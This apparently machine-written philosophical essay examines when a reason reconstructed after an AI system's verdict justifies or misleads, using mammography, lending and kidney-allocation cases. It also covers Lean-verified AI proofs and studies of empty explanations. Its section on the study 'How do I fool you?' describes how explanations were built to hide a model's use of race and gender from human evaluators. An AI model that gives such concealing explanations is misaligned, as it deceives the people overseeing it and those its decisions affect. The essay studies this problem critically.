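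The two papers disagree about explanation software. Babic and colleagues think LIME and similar methods would fail Tom because their output doesn't report what led to the algorithm's decision and doesn't reliably track what matters morally. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of examples. No heatmap could show that Tom's place in the queue is fair, but one can direct a radiologist to a lesion in a lung, and seeing the lesion gives her evidence of her own.

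### A dilemma about sufficient reasons

Suppose the radiologist gives a reason for Ana's biopsy. If the reason is enough by itself to justify the biopsy, it is unclear why anyone needed the machine, since any radiologist who knew the reason could have recommended the same thing. If it isn't enough, the justification must come from something else, most likely the system's accuracy. The problem is greater with superhuman systems, because hospitals want them for the judgments that experts' own reasons would not support.

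Babic and colleagues discuss a similar argument that the philosopher Scott Robbins made in 2019. Robbins argues that people can judge whether a machine decided on acceptable grounds only if they already know which considerations are acceptable, and that if they know this, they don't need machine learning. Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to consider only college grades and an admission test, yet not know which combination of the two picks out the most talented students, which a machine could learn from data.

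This answers Robbins, but the dilemma remains. Suppose the law school's model rejects a woman with excellent grades and a middling test score, and the dean writes that her score was too low. The score is an acceptable consideration, but whether it was low enough to outweigh her grades depends on the model's weights. The dean's reason therefore supports the rejection only when combined with those weights. He can be fairly sure that the score played some part, because the model had only two inputs. The system that read Ana's mammogram had millions of pixels as input, and nobody restricted it to features that radiologists accept.

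### Ana's asymmetry and Ruth's mass

We can use invented numbers to work out how strong a reason has to be. Suppose this time that Ana's probability of cancer before the flag is 1%, and that doctors recommend a biopsy once the probability reaches 10%. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, meaning one woman has cancer for every 99 who don't. If a sign is 30 times as common in women with cancer as in women without, finding it multiplies the odds by 30. The 10% threshold is the same as odds of 11 to 99, so a reason must multiply the odds by at least 11 to justify a biopsy on its own.

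The flag multiplies the odds by 30, which makes them 30 to 99, or about 23%. The asymmetry alone multiplies the original odds by 1.5, which makes them 1.5 to 99, or about 1.5%. The biopsy is a good decision, but the reason in the report doesn't support it. Radiologists send women home at 1.5%, and reaching the threshold would take six independent signs as strong as the asymmetry. A colleague who knew these numbers and had only the report would conclude that Ana's radiologist had made a mistake.

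The system also flags another patient, Ruth, whose scan the radiologist had passed as normal. The radiologist looks again and finds a small mass with ragged edges, half hidden by dense tissue. Such a mass multiplies the odds of cancer by 15, which raises the probability to about 13%. The mass is enough on its own to justify a biopsy, whether the system responded to it or to something else. But the radiologist would never have found the mass without the system, so the dilemma is wrong to assume that a sufficient reason makes the system unnecessary.

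A reason can also be too weak to justify a decision on its own but still be needed to justify it. Suppose Ana's hospital had a poorer system, whose flags multiplied the odds by only 8. The flag would then bring her to 7.5%, which is not enough. If the system had not already responded to the asymmetry, the two together would multiply the odds by 12 and bring her to almost 11%. The radiologist could then justify the biopsy only by citing both.

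With the better system, the flag alone reaches the threshold. Doctors disagree about whether they may rely on such a flag without other evidence. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes a "Validation View", on which doctors may use a system's output if the system has passed the tests that drugs and medical devices must pass. Babic and colleagues make a similar point about paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although nobody fully understands how it works.

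Holm accepts that a system's accuracy may be enough in some cases, but not when doctor and patient should decide together. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, a system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. If her doctor can say only that the system is accurate, they have little to discuss. A reconstructed reason might help. The doctor might discover that the woman carries a gene variant for which guidelines already support the operation, and they could discuss that even if the system had not used it. But if the doctor offers a reason as weak as Ana's asymmetry, they will spend the conversation on a fact that should hardly affect her choice.

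Holm also points out that no probability can determine what to do, because the answer depends on what the patient values. The 10% threshold reflects such values. Suppose Ana dreads the needle and would accept a biopsy only if her probability of cancer were at least 30%. The flag alone gives 23%, which would not be enough. If the asymmetry is independent evidence, the two together give about 31%, so the slight asymmetry would change her decision.

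### Reasons that are hard to find and easy to check

Ruth's mass was hard to find, but any radiologist can see it once somebody points to it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people check the AI's answer. In one example, software reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the software or solve the maze herself. If the software draws the path, she can follow it in seconds.

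It doesn't matter to her how the software found the path. Fok and Weld compare this to people who solve a problem by quick intuition and then justify the answer by slower reasoning. The slower reasoning misreports how they got the answer, but it is good enough if it lets others check the answer.

Fok and Weld collected results on 29 tasks in which people made decisions with an AI's advice and an explanation. On 21 of them, people working with the AI did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. On five they did, and each time the explanation let them check the answer. On the other three, they outperformed both even without an explanation. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, and they already knew the results, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

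Such a check can often confirm an answer but not refute it. If the path in the drawing runs through a wall, the maze may still have another way out. A radiologist who finds nothing on a flagged scan has not shown that the system was wrong. The woman's probability of cancer falls somewhat, but it may well stay above 10%.

Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits and ask which is nearest. They suspect that a path to the recommended exit would no longer help much, because people would have to compare it with paths to the other two. Tom's place in the kidney queue raises the same problem. Suppose his doctor tells him a transplant would give him only four more years. This may be true and easy to confirm, but it justifies 57th place only if the people above him would gain more or need the kidney more urgently, and he can't see their files.

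### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics offers the clearest cases of reasons that are hard to find but easy to check. In August 2026 the AI company OpenAI published ten results by its then-unreleased model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each result solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean proofs have the word "sorry" in place of any missing step, and the published proofs did not contain it.

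Somebody who doubts one of these theorems can run the checker herself without knowing how Astra found the proof or how often it had been right before. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI did not reveal how many other problems Astra had tried and failed to solve. That number would help people judge Astra, but it doesn't affect whether the ten proofs are valid.

The computer confirms that the steps lead to a certain formal statement, but a person must still confirm that this statement means what mathematicians meant by the original problem. Wolfram Cloud's *AI for Mathematics* calls this task semantic review.

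OpenAI's much larger release of 6 October 2026 is a more mixed case. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an unreleased model that had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. It is unclear whether any of the three had a Lean version. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification.

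A proof in ordinary mathematical prose can be as hard to check as it was to find. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts often need months or years to review a major result. Until they finish, the manuscript may be only plausible, and a single wrong sign can invalidate the proof.

OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten groups of results. A theorem whose proof Lean has checked is just as secure if the summary misdescribes how the model found the proof. But mathematicians also want proofs they can understand and build on, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports doubts about whether such solutions are clear enough for that. A reader who wanted to learn how to find such proofs would have good reason to care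 whether the summaries were faithful.

### Why diagnosis and lending rarely resemble mathematics

Unlike a checked proof, which settles whether its theorem is true, Ruth's mass does not settle whether she has cancer. Her radiologist can confirm the mass, but only 13% of women with such a mass have cancer. That is enough to justify a biopsy, which requires only a 10% probability of cancer. So a medical reason can justify a decision without proving the verdict, as long as doctors can confirm the sign and know roughly how much weight to give it.

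Conclusive checks in medicine usually have drawbacks. For Ana, the conclusive check is the biopsy, so nobody can use its result to justify ordering it. The surgeon in Ningbo had an easier choice, because he could order a contrast scan before deciding whether to operate.

Many superhuman verdicts may have no single sufficient reason. Suppose the system flagged Ana's scan because of thirty faint, independent cues, each of which multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.12. Together they would multiply the odds by about 30. If an engineer found one of these cues and the radiologist cited it in her report, she would be giving a reason the machine did use, but that cue alone would raise Ana's probability of cancer only from 1% to 1.1%. Even a faithful reason can therefore fail to justify the decision. To justify it, the radiologist would have to cite most or all of the cues, or else the system's record.

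Lending is even less like mathematics. Fok and Weld imagine two people who send a bank identical loan applications. One later repays and the other defaults. Because the applications were identical, no reason drawn from them could have shown what either person would do. If the bank refuses Samir, it never learns whether he would have repaid.

The loan officer can still check how often people with debts like Samir's default. Suppose the figure is 7%, which is under the bank's limit of 8%. Then by the bank's own standard, his debts don't justify refusing him. They are a real reason against the loan, just as the asymmetry is a real reason for the biopsy, but neither is strong enough.

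### Support found by someone who knows the answer

The calculation for Ruth assumed that a ragged mass multiplies the odds of cancer by 15, but this number depends on how radiologists find such masses. Suppose that radiologists who don't know about any flag report a ragged mass in 30% of women with cancer and 2% of women without it, which gives the factor of 15. When they know that a very accurate system has flagged the scan, they look longer and read doubtful shadows as masses, so they report a ragged mass in 45% of women with cancer and 9% of women without it. They find more of the cancers, but a reported mass now multiplies the odds by only 5, which would put Ruth's chance of cancer below 5%. The radiologist would write the same report, but it would no longer justify the biopsy without the flag.

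The problem gets worse if the radiologist doesn't know what she is looking for. Suppose she checks 40 features of a scan, each of which looks abnormal in 5% of healthy women, independently of the others. She will find at least one abnormality in 87% of healthy women. Even if she found one in every woman with cancer, finding one would multiply the odds of cancer by only about 1.15. OpenAI's model, by contrast, could fail on thousands of problems without weakening the proofs that Lean had checked, because repeated attempts don't make a false theorem provable.

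People who know the answer may also leave out evidence against it. Suppose last year's mammogram shows the same mass in Ruth's breast, unchanged, which is less common with cancers than with harmless masses and so multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.4. If the radiologist had found the mass without knowing about the flag, the mass and its lack of change would together multiply the odds by 6, bringing Ruth's chance of cancer to under 6%. A report that mentions only the mass would be accurate, but it would make the case for a biopsy seem twice as strong as it is.

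Hatherley and colleagues mention one safeguard, making doctors record their own judgment before they see the system's. This would help anybody who reviewed Ana's case, since the record would show that her radiologist had found nothing worth reporting on the first reading. But it wouldn't help the radiologist decide how much weight to give something she notices on the second.

A blind check by a colleague would help more. The hospital could show him ten marked spots on ten different scans, only one of which the system had flagged, without telling him which one. The marks would still show him where to look, but he wouldn't know which spot the system had found suspicious. If he reports a ragged mass at Ruth's spot and nothing at the other nine, her radiologist can give the mass much more weight. If he reports a slight asymmetry at Ana's spot and at seven of the other nine, the asymmetry should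 get almost none.

### When a reconstruction justifies a decision

A reconstructed reason can justify a decision even if the machine didn't use it. The reason has to be true of the case, and somebody who doesn't know the verdict should be able to confirm it. It also has to be strong enough to support the decision after the expert has allowed for how she found it and for the evidence against the decision. A practical test is whether she would make the same decision for that reason alone if the machine had not flagged the case. Ruth's radiologist would recommend a biopsy for any woman with such a mass, but Ana's would not recommend one for every woman with a slight asymmetry.

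A weaker reason can still be part of a justification that includes the machine's verdict. Ana's radiologist could write that a system flagged her scan, that about 23% of the women it flags have cancer, and that she also sees a slight asymmetry, which slightly raises the probability. This would justify the biopsy without explaining what the system responded to. But the 23% figure has to come from women like Ana. If the system is less accurate on her hospital's machines, and its flags multiply the odds of cancer by 10 instead of 30, her probability is about 9% and the flag alone no longer reaches the threshold.

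Babic and colleagues add in a note that an account is a worse justification to the extent that it misleads. So although their theory doesn't require Ana's radiologist to explain the machine, it gives little support to the report she actually wrote.

To justify refusing Samir a loan, the bank needs a good reason and also has to show that it applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose, contrary to the earlier figure, that 9% of people with his debts default, so that the debts alone would put him over the bank's limit. Suppose also that the model actually refused him because of his ethnic background, and that it approves other people with the same debts and otherwise similar files. The bank then can't justify the refusal by pointing to his debts, however well they predict default, because it lends to others with the same debts. In Ruth's case, it would not matter much if the system had used a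 bad reason. If it had flagged her scan because of a label in the corner, she would still have the mass, and the biopsy would still be in her interest.

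## When a reconstructed reason misleads the person who receives it

Ana's radiologist recommended a biopsy because the AI flagged her scan. Every sentence in her report is true. The scan does show a slight asymmetry, and the radiologist does recommend a biopsy. But anybody who reads those two statements together will think that the asymmetry prompted the recommendation.

### Lying, misleading and honest error

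On the usual definition, a person lies if she says something she believes to be false and intends someone to believe it. She misleads him if her words lead him to a false belief, even if she didn't lie or mean to mislead him. A false statement that she sincerely believes is an honest error, but it may mislead him as badly as a lie would.

The loan officer who told Samir that the bank had refused him because of his debts may have known that she was guessing. If she thought the real reason was probably something else, she was lying. If she had no opinion either way, she was not quite lying. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for what people say without caring whether it is true.

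She might also believe what she wrote. After hundreds of such letters, she may feel she knows which applicants the model scores badly and why. In that case her error is honest, though perhaps careless. Nobody told her whether the earlier letters were right, so writing them taught her nothing about the model.

Often the trouble starts with the bank's managers. Suppose their software requires loan officers to pick one of twelve reasons from a menu before closing a file, and "model score" isn't on it. Every officer may choose honestly, and the managers write no letters, so perhaps nobody lies. But the managers know that the model produces only a number, so they can work out that most of the letters contain guesses. They are also the only people who could change the menu. At the end of the year, somebody will count the entries and report that the bank refused 41% of unsuccessful applicants because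 of their debts. Readers could easily mistake this for a fact about the model, when it only shows how often officers picked that reason.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) warn in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that demand for user-friendly software encourages developers of language models to make explanations more plausible, possibly making them less faithful. A menu of reasons without an "unknown" option likewise encourages people to choose a plausible reason even when they don't know the actual one.

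### When a true sentence misleads

The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that speakers convey more than their words mean, because listeners assume that whatever a speaker mentions is relevant. He called this extra content an implicature, and a speaker can cancel it without contradicting herself. Ana's radiologist could write, "There is a slight asymmetry, although I noticed it only after software had flagged the scan." The second half doesn't contradict the first, so her original sentence implied, but did not state, that the asymmetry had prompted the biopsy. It implied this because doctors normally list the findings that led to a recommendation.

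What Ana infers from the sentence also depends on what she already knows. If she has never heard of the software, she will form a false belief about the radiologist, but none about the software. If the radiologist instead tells her, "The AI flagged your scan, and there is a slight asymmetry," that corrects her belief about the radiologist. But she will probably conclude that the AI flagged the asymmetry, and nobody knows whether it did.

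Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, found the same problem in software that classifies text in two stages. One part selects a few words, and another classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually accept the selected words as a faithful explanation, since the second part had no other input. One example is the film review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The first part might reach a verdict because of "Iran", then pass on only "disappointed" because that word will produce the same verdict. A reader who sees "disappointed" highlighted will assume the program based its verdict on that word. The highlight correctly shows what the second part received, but the reader gives it a role it didn't have, as Ana would with the asymmetry.

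People can also mislead by choosing among true statements. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) imagine that a model rejects a job applicant called Kenji. He would have got the job with one more year of experience, and he would also have got it if he were white. An employer could truthfully tell him only about the experience, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking". Explanation software might well do the same, because it typically searches for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Huang and Grote think Kenji should still be able to challenge the decision on racial grounds.

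### How a wrong reason does harm

The argument that such reasons harm people runs as follows:

1. The person takes the reason she receives to be the one that produced the decision.
2. She acts on it, or it reassures her.
3. The decision actually depended on something else.
4. So she contests the wrong point, changes the wrong thing, or trusts a system that nobody has checked.

Samir believes the letter, because a bank presumably knows why it refused him. He checks the bank's list of his debts, finds it correct, and sees nothing to complain about, so the deposits that the bank's software failed to import are still missing from his file. He then sells his car to pay off a loan. His debt payments fall by a third, but his estimated risk hardly changes, and the bank refuses him again. He now has no car, and the roof has leaked for another winter. He could have kept the car and got the loan by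 phoning the bank about the missing deposits.

Other customers suffer too, because the reconstructed reasons hide the fault that affects them all. Suppose the same fault affects 300 refused applicants in a year. Officers tell 120 of them that their debts are too high, 90 that they haven't been in their jobs long enough, and 90 that their accounts are too new. The applicants then complain about three different things, and each complaint looks routine. If all 300 letters had mentioned irregular deposits, somebody in the complaints department would probably have noticed the pattern within weeks.

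The argument doesn't apply to everyone who receives a wrong reason. Samir might not believe the letter, or he might go to another bank. If that bank does consider debts, selling the car could even help him.

Samir can also challenge the decision without knowing what produced it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes three kinds of evidence that should, by a lender's own standards, persuade it to reverse a refusal. The applicant can show that the lender's data about him are wrong, that equally good models disagree about him, or that the lender overlooked something important. A contract guaranteeing Samir work for three years would be good evidence that he will repay, whatever the model used. But to find an error in the data he has to know where to look, and the reason given in the letter led him to look in the wrong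 place.

A faithful reason wouldn't necessarily have got him the loan, either. Freiesleben and colleagues show that when the output of common explanation software conflicts with common sense, this proves at most that the model is wrong about some case near the applicant's, and it may still be right about his.

Ana has less to contest or change, but a wrong reason could hurt her by influencing which spot doctors biopsy. If the system responded to a texture across the whole breast but the radiologist aims the needle at the asymmetry, a clear result will reassure Ana more than it should.

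### Experiments with empty reasons

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested whether people need a reason to have any content before they accept it. An experimenter approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", or a real one, "because I'm in a rush".

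The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person. For small favours, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty reason and 94% when given the real one, that the experimenter was in a rush. For large favours, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%.

Popular accounts tend to leave out the large favour and suggest that the word "because" is enough to win agreement. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, objects that the study was too small to show much, with between 15 and 25 people in each group. With small and large favours combined, agreement rose from 37.5% to 50% when the empty reason was given, a difference of 12.5 points with a standard error of 11, so it could easily be chance. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), Folkes reported two further experiments at copying machines that did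 not replicate the result, though the requests differed somewhat from the originals. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

The large favour is closer to Samir's situation, because he has a lot at stake. The empty reason had no effect there, while claiming to be in a rush seemed to help, though the evidence was weak. The experimenter presumably wasn't in a rush, since the next step was to go back to a table and count the other person's copies. So the reason that seemed to work was plausible but false, like the one in Samir's letter.

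Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with an app that recommended meals. Thirty people used it to plan a diet for their mother, who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read that the app used the details to calculate calories and nutritional values, and saw how certain each recommendation was.

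Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw detailed ones. Because the groups were so small, Eiband and colleagues describe these results without testing them statistically. The empty explanations also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, which is a reason of sorts. There was no algorithm. The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance, so the detailed explanations were as unfaithful as the empty ones, and none of the participants could have known this.

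Bad explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People tended to rely on their own intuition, and those who received bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations made little sense to them. This is a problem for honest doctors, because an engineer's faithful account of Ana's flag, with its hundreds of tiny differences in brightness, might make her trust the system less than it deserves.

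### Explanations that hide a forbidden feature

The clearest evidence that a convincing explanation can hide something important comes from Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*. They asked law students which facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether he is safe to release on bail. The students most wanted it to use previous jail terms and missed court dates, and were most opposed to it using race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored previous jail terms and missed court dates.

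Researchers showed 41 students either a model or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to use it. Of those who saw the model, 9.1% said yes. One explanation included race and gender along with the facts the students wanted the model to use, jail terms and missed court dates, and 10% of those who saw it trusted the model. Among students whose explanation left out all four, 70% trusted the model. The most misleading explanation left out only race and gender, and 88% of those who saw it trusted the model.

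This last explanation was a set of rules that matched the model's answers in 98.2% of new cases. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even perfect agreement doesn't rule out such deception. Suppose a model uses one number, and a second number in the data always equals it. A rule based on the second number will match every prediction, although the model never used that number. In real data, facts such as a person's postcode can similarly stand in for race.

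Each group had only about ten students, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is unlikely to be chance. The explanation gave the students no sign of the problem, so they weren't foolish to trust the model. Of six other students who could ask for explanations broken down by race and gender, only one trusted it.

These students were judging a model whose verdicts would affect people in jail rather than themselves, and the people with the meal app were choosing somebody else's lunch. There seems to be much less evidence about people who are themselves the subject of a decision. A useful study would follow real applicants and record how they used the reason they received, including whether they appealed, what they argued, and whether they succeeded the second time. Researchers can't ethically give real applicants false reasons, but lenders who guess are already doing so. A lender could check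 the reasons in its old letters against its model, then compare the applicants whose officers had guessed right with those whose officers had guessed wrong.

People affected by a decision may well read an explanation of it more carefully than volunteers do. This would protect Samir from an empty reason, but hardly from the one he got, because he will find that his debts are high and that people with high debts default more often.

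### Whether comfort survives disclosure

People who supply reconstructed reasons often mean well. Ana is frightened, and hearing "a computer flagged your scan and we don't know why" may frighten her more. "There is a slight asymmetry, and we'd like to check it" sounds like ordinary medicine, and it gives her something to picture, look up and discuss with her sister. Offering an explanation also shows that the doctor thinks Ana deserves one.

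We can judge these benefits by asking what would remain if the radiologist added that the asymmetry is only her guess about what the system saw. Ana would lose her comfort if it came from thinking somebody understood the flag, but the admission shouldn't make much difference if she was calm because a doctor had looked carefully and could tell her what would happen next. Ana can also find comfort in the figures. If 23% of the women whom the system flags have cancer, 77% do not, and her doctor can tell her so without guessing.

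The admission makes Ana's consent better informed, because she can decide how much weight to give the asymmetry. It also makes the explanation more respectful. If the radiologist expects the reason to comfort Ana only while Ana doesn't know its source, she is managing Ana's feelings instead of informing her. Some patients prefer not to hear details, and a doctor can respect that by telling them less, without saying anything misleading.

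But an admission may not be enough to correct the false impression. Lakkaraju and Bastani told their students beforehand that the explanations were correlational, not causal, and the misleading ones still misled them. If a sentence of small print under Ana's report left her just as reassured, it would most likely be because she hadn't taken it in.

### What Ana's doctor could say

An honest statement would keep apart what the system did, how often it is right, what the radiologist has seen for herself, and what she is only guessing. With the figures used earlier, she might tell Ana:

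> Software that reads mammograms flagged your scan after I had read it and found nothing wrong. Of every 100 women it flags at this hospital, about 23 turn out to have cancer. That is why I recommend a biopsy. When I looked again, I saw one spot in your left breast where the tissue is slightly denser than in your right. Many healthy women have this, and I wouldn't recommend a biopsy for it alone. I don't know whether the software responded to that spot, because nobody has tested that.

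Saying this takes less than a minute. Ana learns that her doctor first thought the scan was normal, which might lead her to ask for a second opinion, and she learns which fact the recommendation depends on.

The order of the verdict and the reason also matters. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that text classifiers should first make a prediction, then select words that support it, and then check that those words lead to the same prediction. A reader can then take the words only as evidence for a prediction already made. Ana hears about the asymmetry after the flag and the recommendation, so she is less likely to think it caused either.

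The third part of the statement is weak here. The radiologist found the asymmetry when she was already looking for a problem, so she can't claim that it confirms the flag. She could tell Ruth much more: "There is a small mass with ragged edges, and a colleague who didn't know about the flag found it too." If a radiologist finds nothing on the second look, she should say that as well.

Samir's bank could use the same four parts, but it would have less excuse for ending with "nobody has tested it". Editing a mammogram may leave traces that affect the result, whereas an engineer at the bank could change the record of Samir's deposits and run the model again in a few minutes. A lender that can find out this easily why it refused someone shouldn't give him a guess, even one labeled as a guess.

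### "Right this often in cases like yours"

Ana's biopsy depends on a track-record reason. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should often be content with such reasons, as it was for decades with aspirin and still is with lithium. An honest doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't invent a mechanism for each patient. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* takes a view similar to London's of at least lower-risk medical AI, provided it passes rigorous performance tests.

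Theunissen and Browning (2022) think an accuracy figure means little by itself. They argue for "institutional explanations", which tell medical staff why they should rely on a system in their own hospital. These explanations cover how the developers measured accuracy, what they assumed, and who checks the system for bias and failures. Patients can't be expected to assess all this. Huang and Grote compare this situation to public trust in science, where experts produce the evidence and everyone else is entitled to know that the evidence exists and is good enough.

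The obvious objection is that every woman who is flagged is told the same thing. Huang and Grote point out that a track record describes the model as a whole, while a person contesting a decision wants to show that something went wrong in her own case. The problem is worse for Samir. If the bank tells him that 11 of every 100 people with his score default, he also learns that 89 repay. He is probably one of the 89, but the figure doesn't help him show it.

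Lenders' track records are also less reliable than hospitals'. Biopsies show which of the flagged women had cancer, but the bank has no such results for the people it refused, so its 11% figure is an extrapolation from people it accepted. To check that figure, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse.

Error rates for separate groups would give people more to contest. Suppose the bank runs this check and finds that 11% of people with Samir's score default, but only 6% of those who are self-employed, as Samir is. By the bank's own limit of 8%, it should lend to him, and he can argue this without knowing how the model works. The bank can't keep dividing people into smaller groups, though. If the sample contained only 50 self-employed people, of whom three defaulted, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

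A good record may also measure the wrong thing. Huang and Grote mention Obermeyer and colleagues' study of health software whose developers used the cost of people's care as a measure of how ill they were. Some very ill people receive little care, so cost can be a misleading measure. Ana could reasonably ask whether the 23 cancers include some that would never have made anyone ill.

A bank can also tell Samir something about his own case without explaining its model. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different decisions for some individuals. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 30 of them would give Samir the loan. Depending on which decision his data warrant, either those 30 or the other 70 are wrong about him, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of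 being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues think the bank should tell him this number. It doesn't prove that the refusal was a mistake, but it is specific to Samir, and for most applicants it might be close to zero.

A blind second reading would do something similar for Ana. A colleague who reads her scan without knowing about the flag gives her evidence that other patients don't share. A bank could have another underwriter read Samir's file without seeing his score. Since the model predicts defaults better than the underwriter does, her disagreement will often be her own mistake, so it shouldn't reverse the decision by itself. But Huang and Grote distinguish between evidence strong enough to overturn a decision and evidence strong enough to start a review, and they ask only for the second.

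They also suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. If the bank gave Samir ten, he could enter lower debt payments, see that his risk hardly changed, and realize that the letter had misled him. He could then use the other nine to look for what mattered. Ten questions might still be too few to expose discrimination, because a model could reject only people with a certain combination of characteristics, and ten characteristics can be combined in 1,023 ways.

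Ana can't edit her own mammogram, but her hospital could have an engineer test a sample of the AI's flags every year by erasing the signs that radiologists had named. The radiologist could then replace the last part of her statement with the finding: "When we tested signs like this one, removing them hardly ever changed the result."
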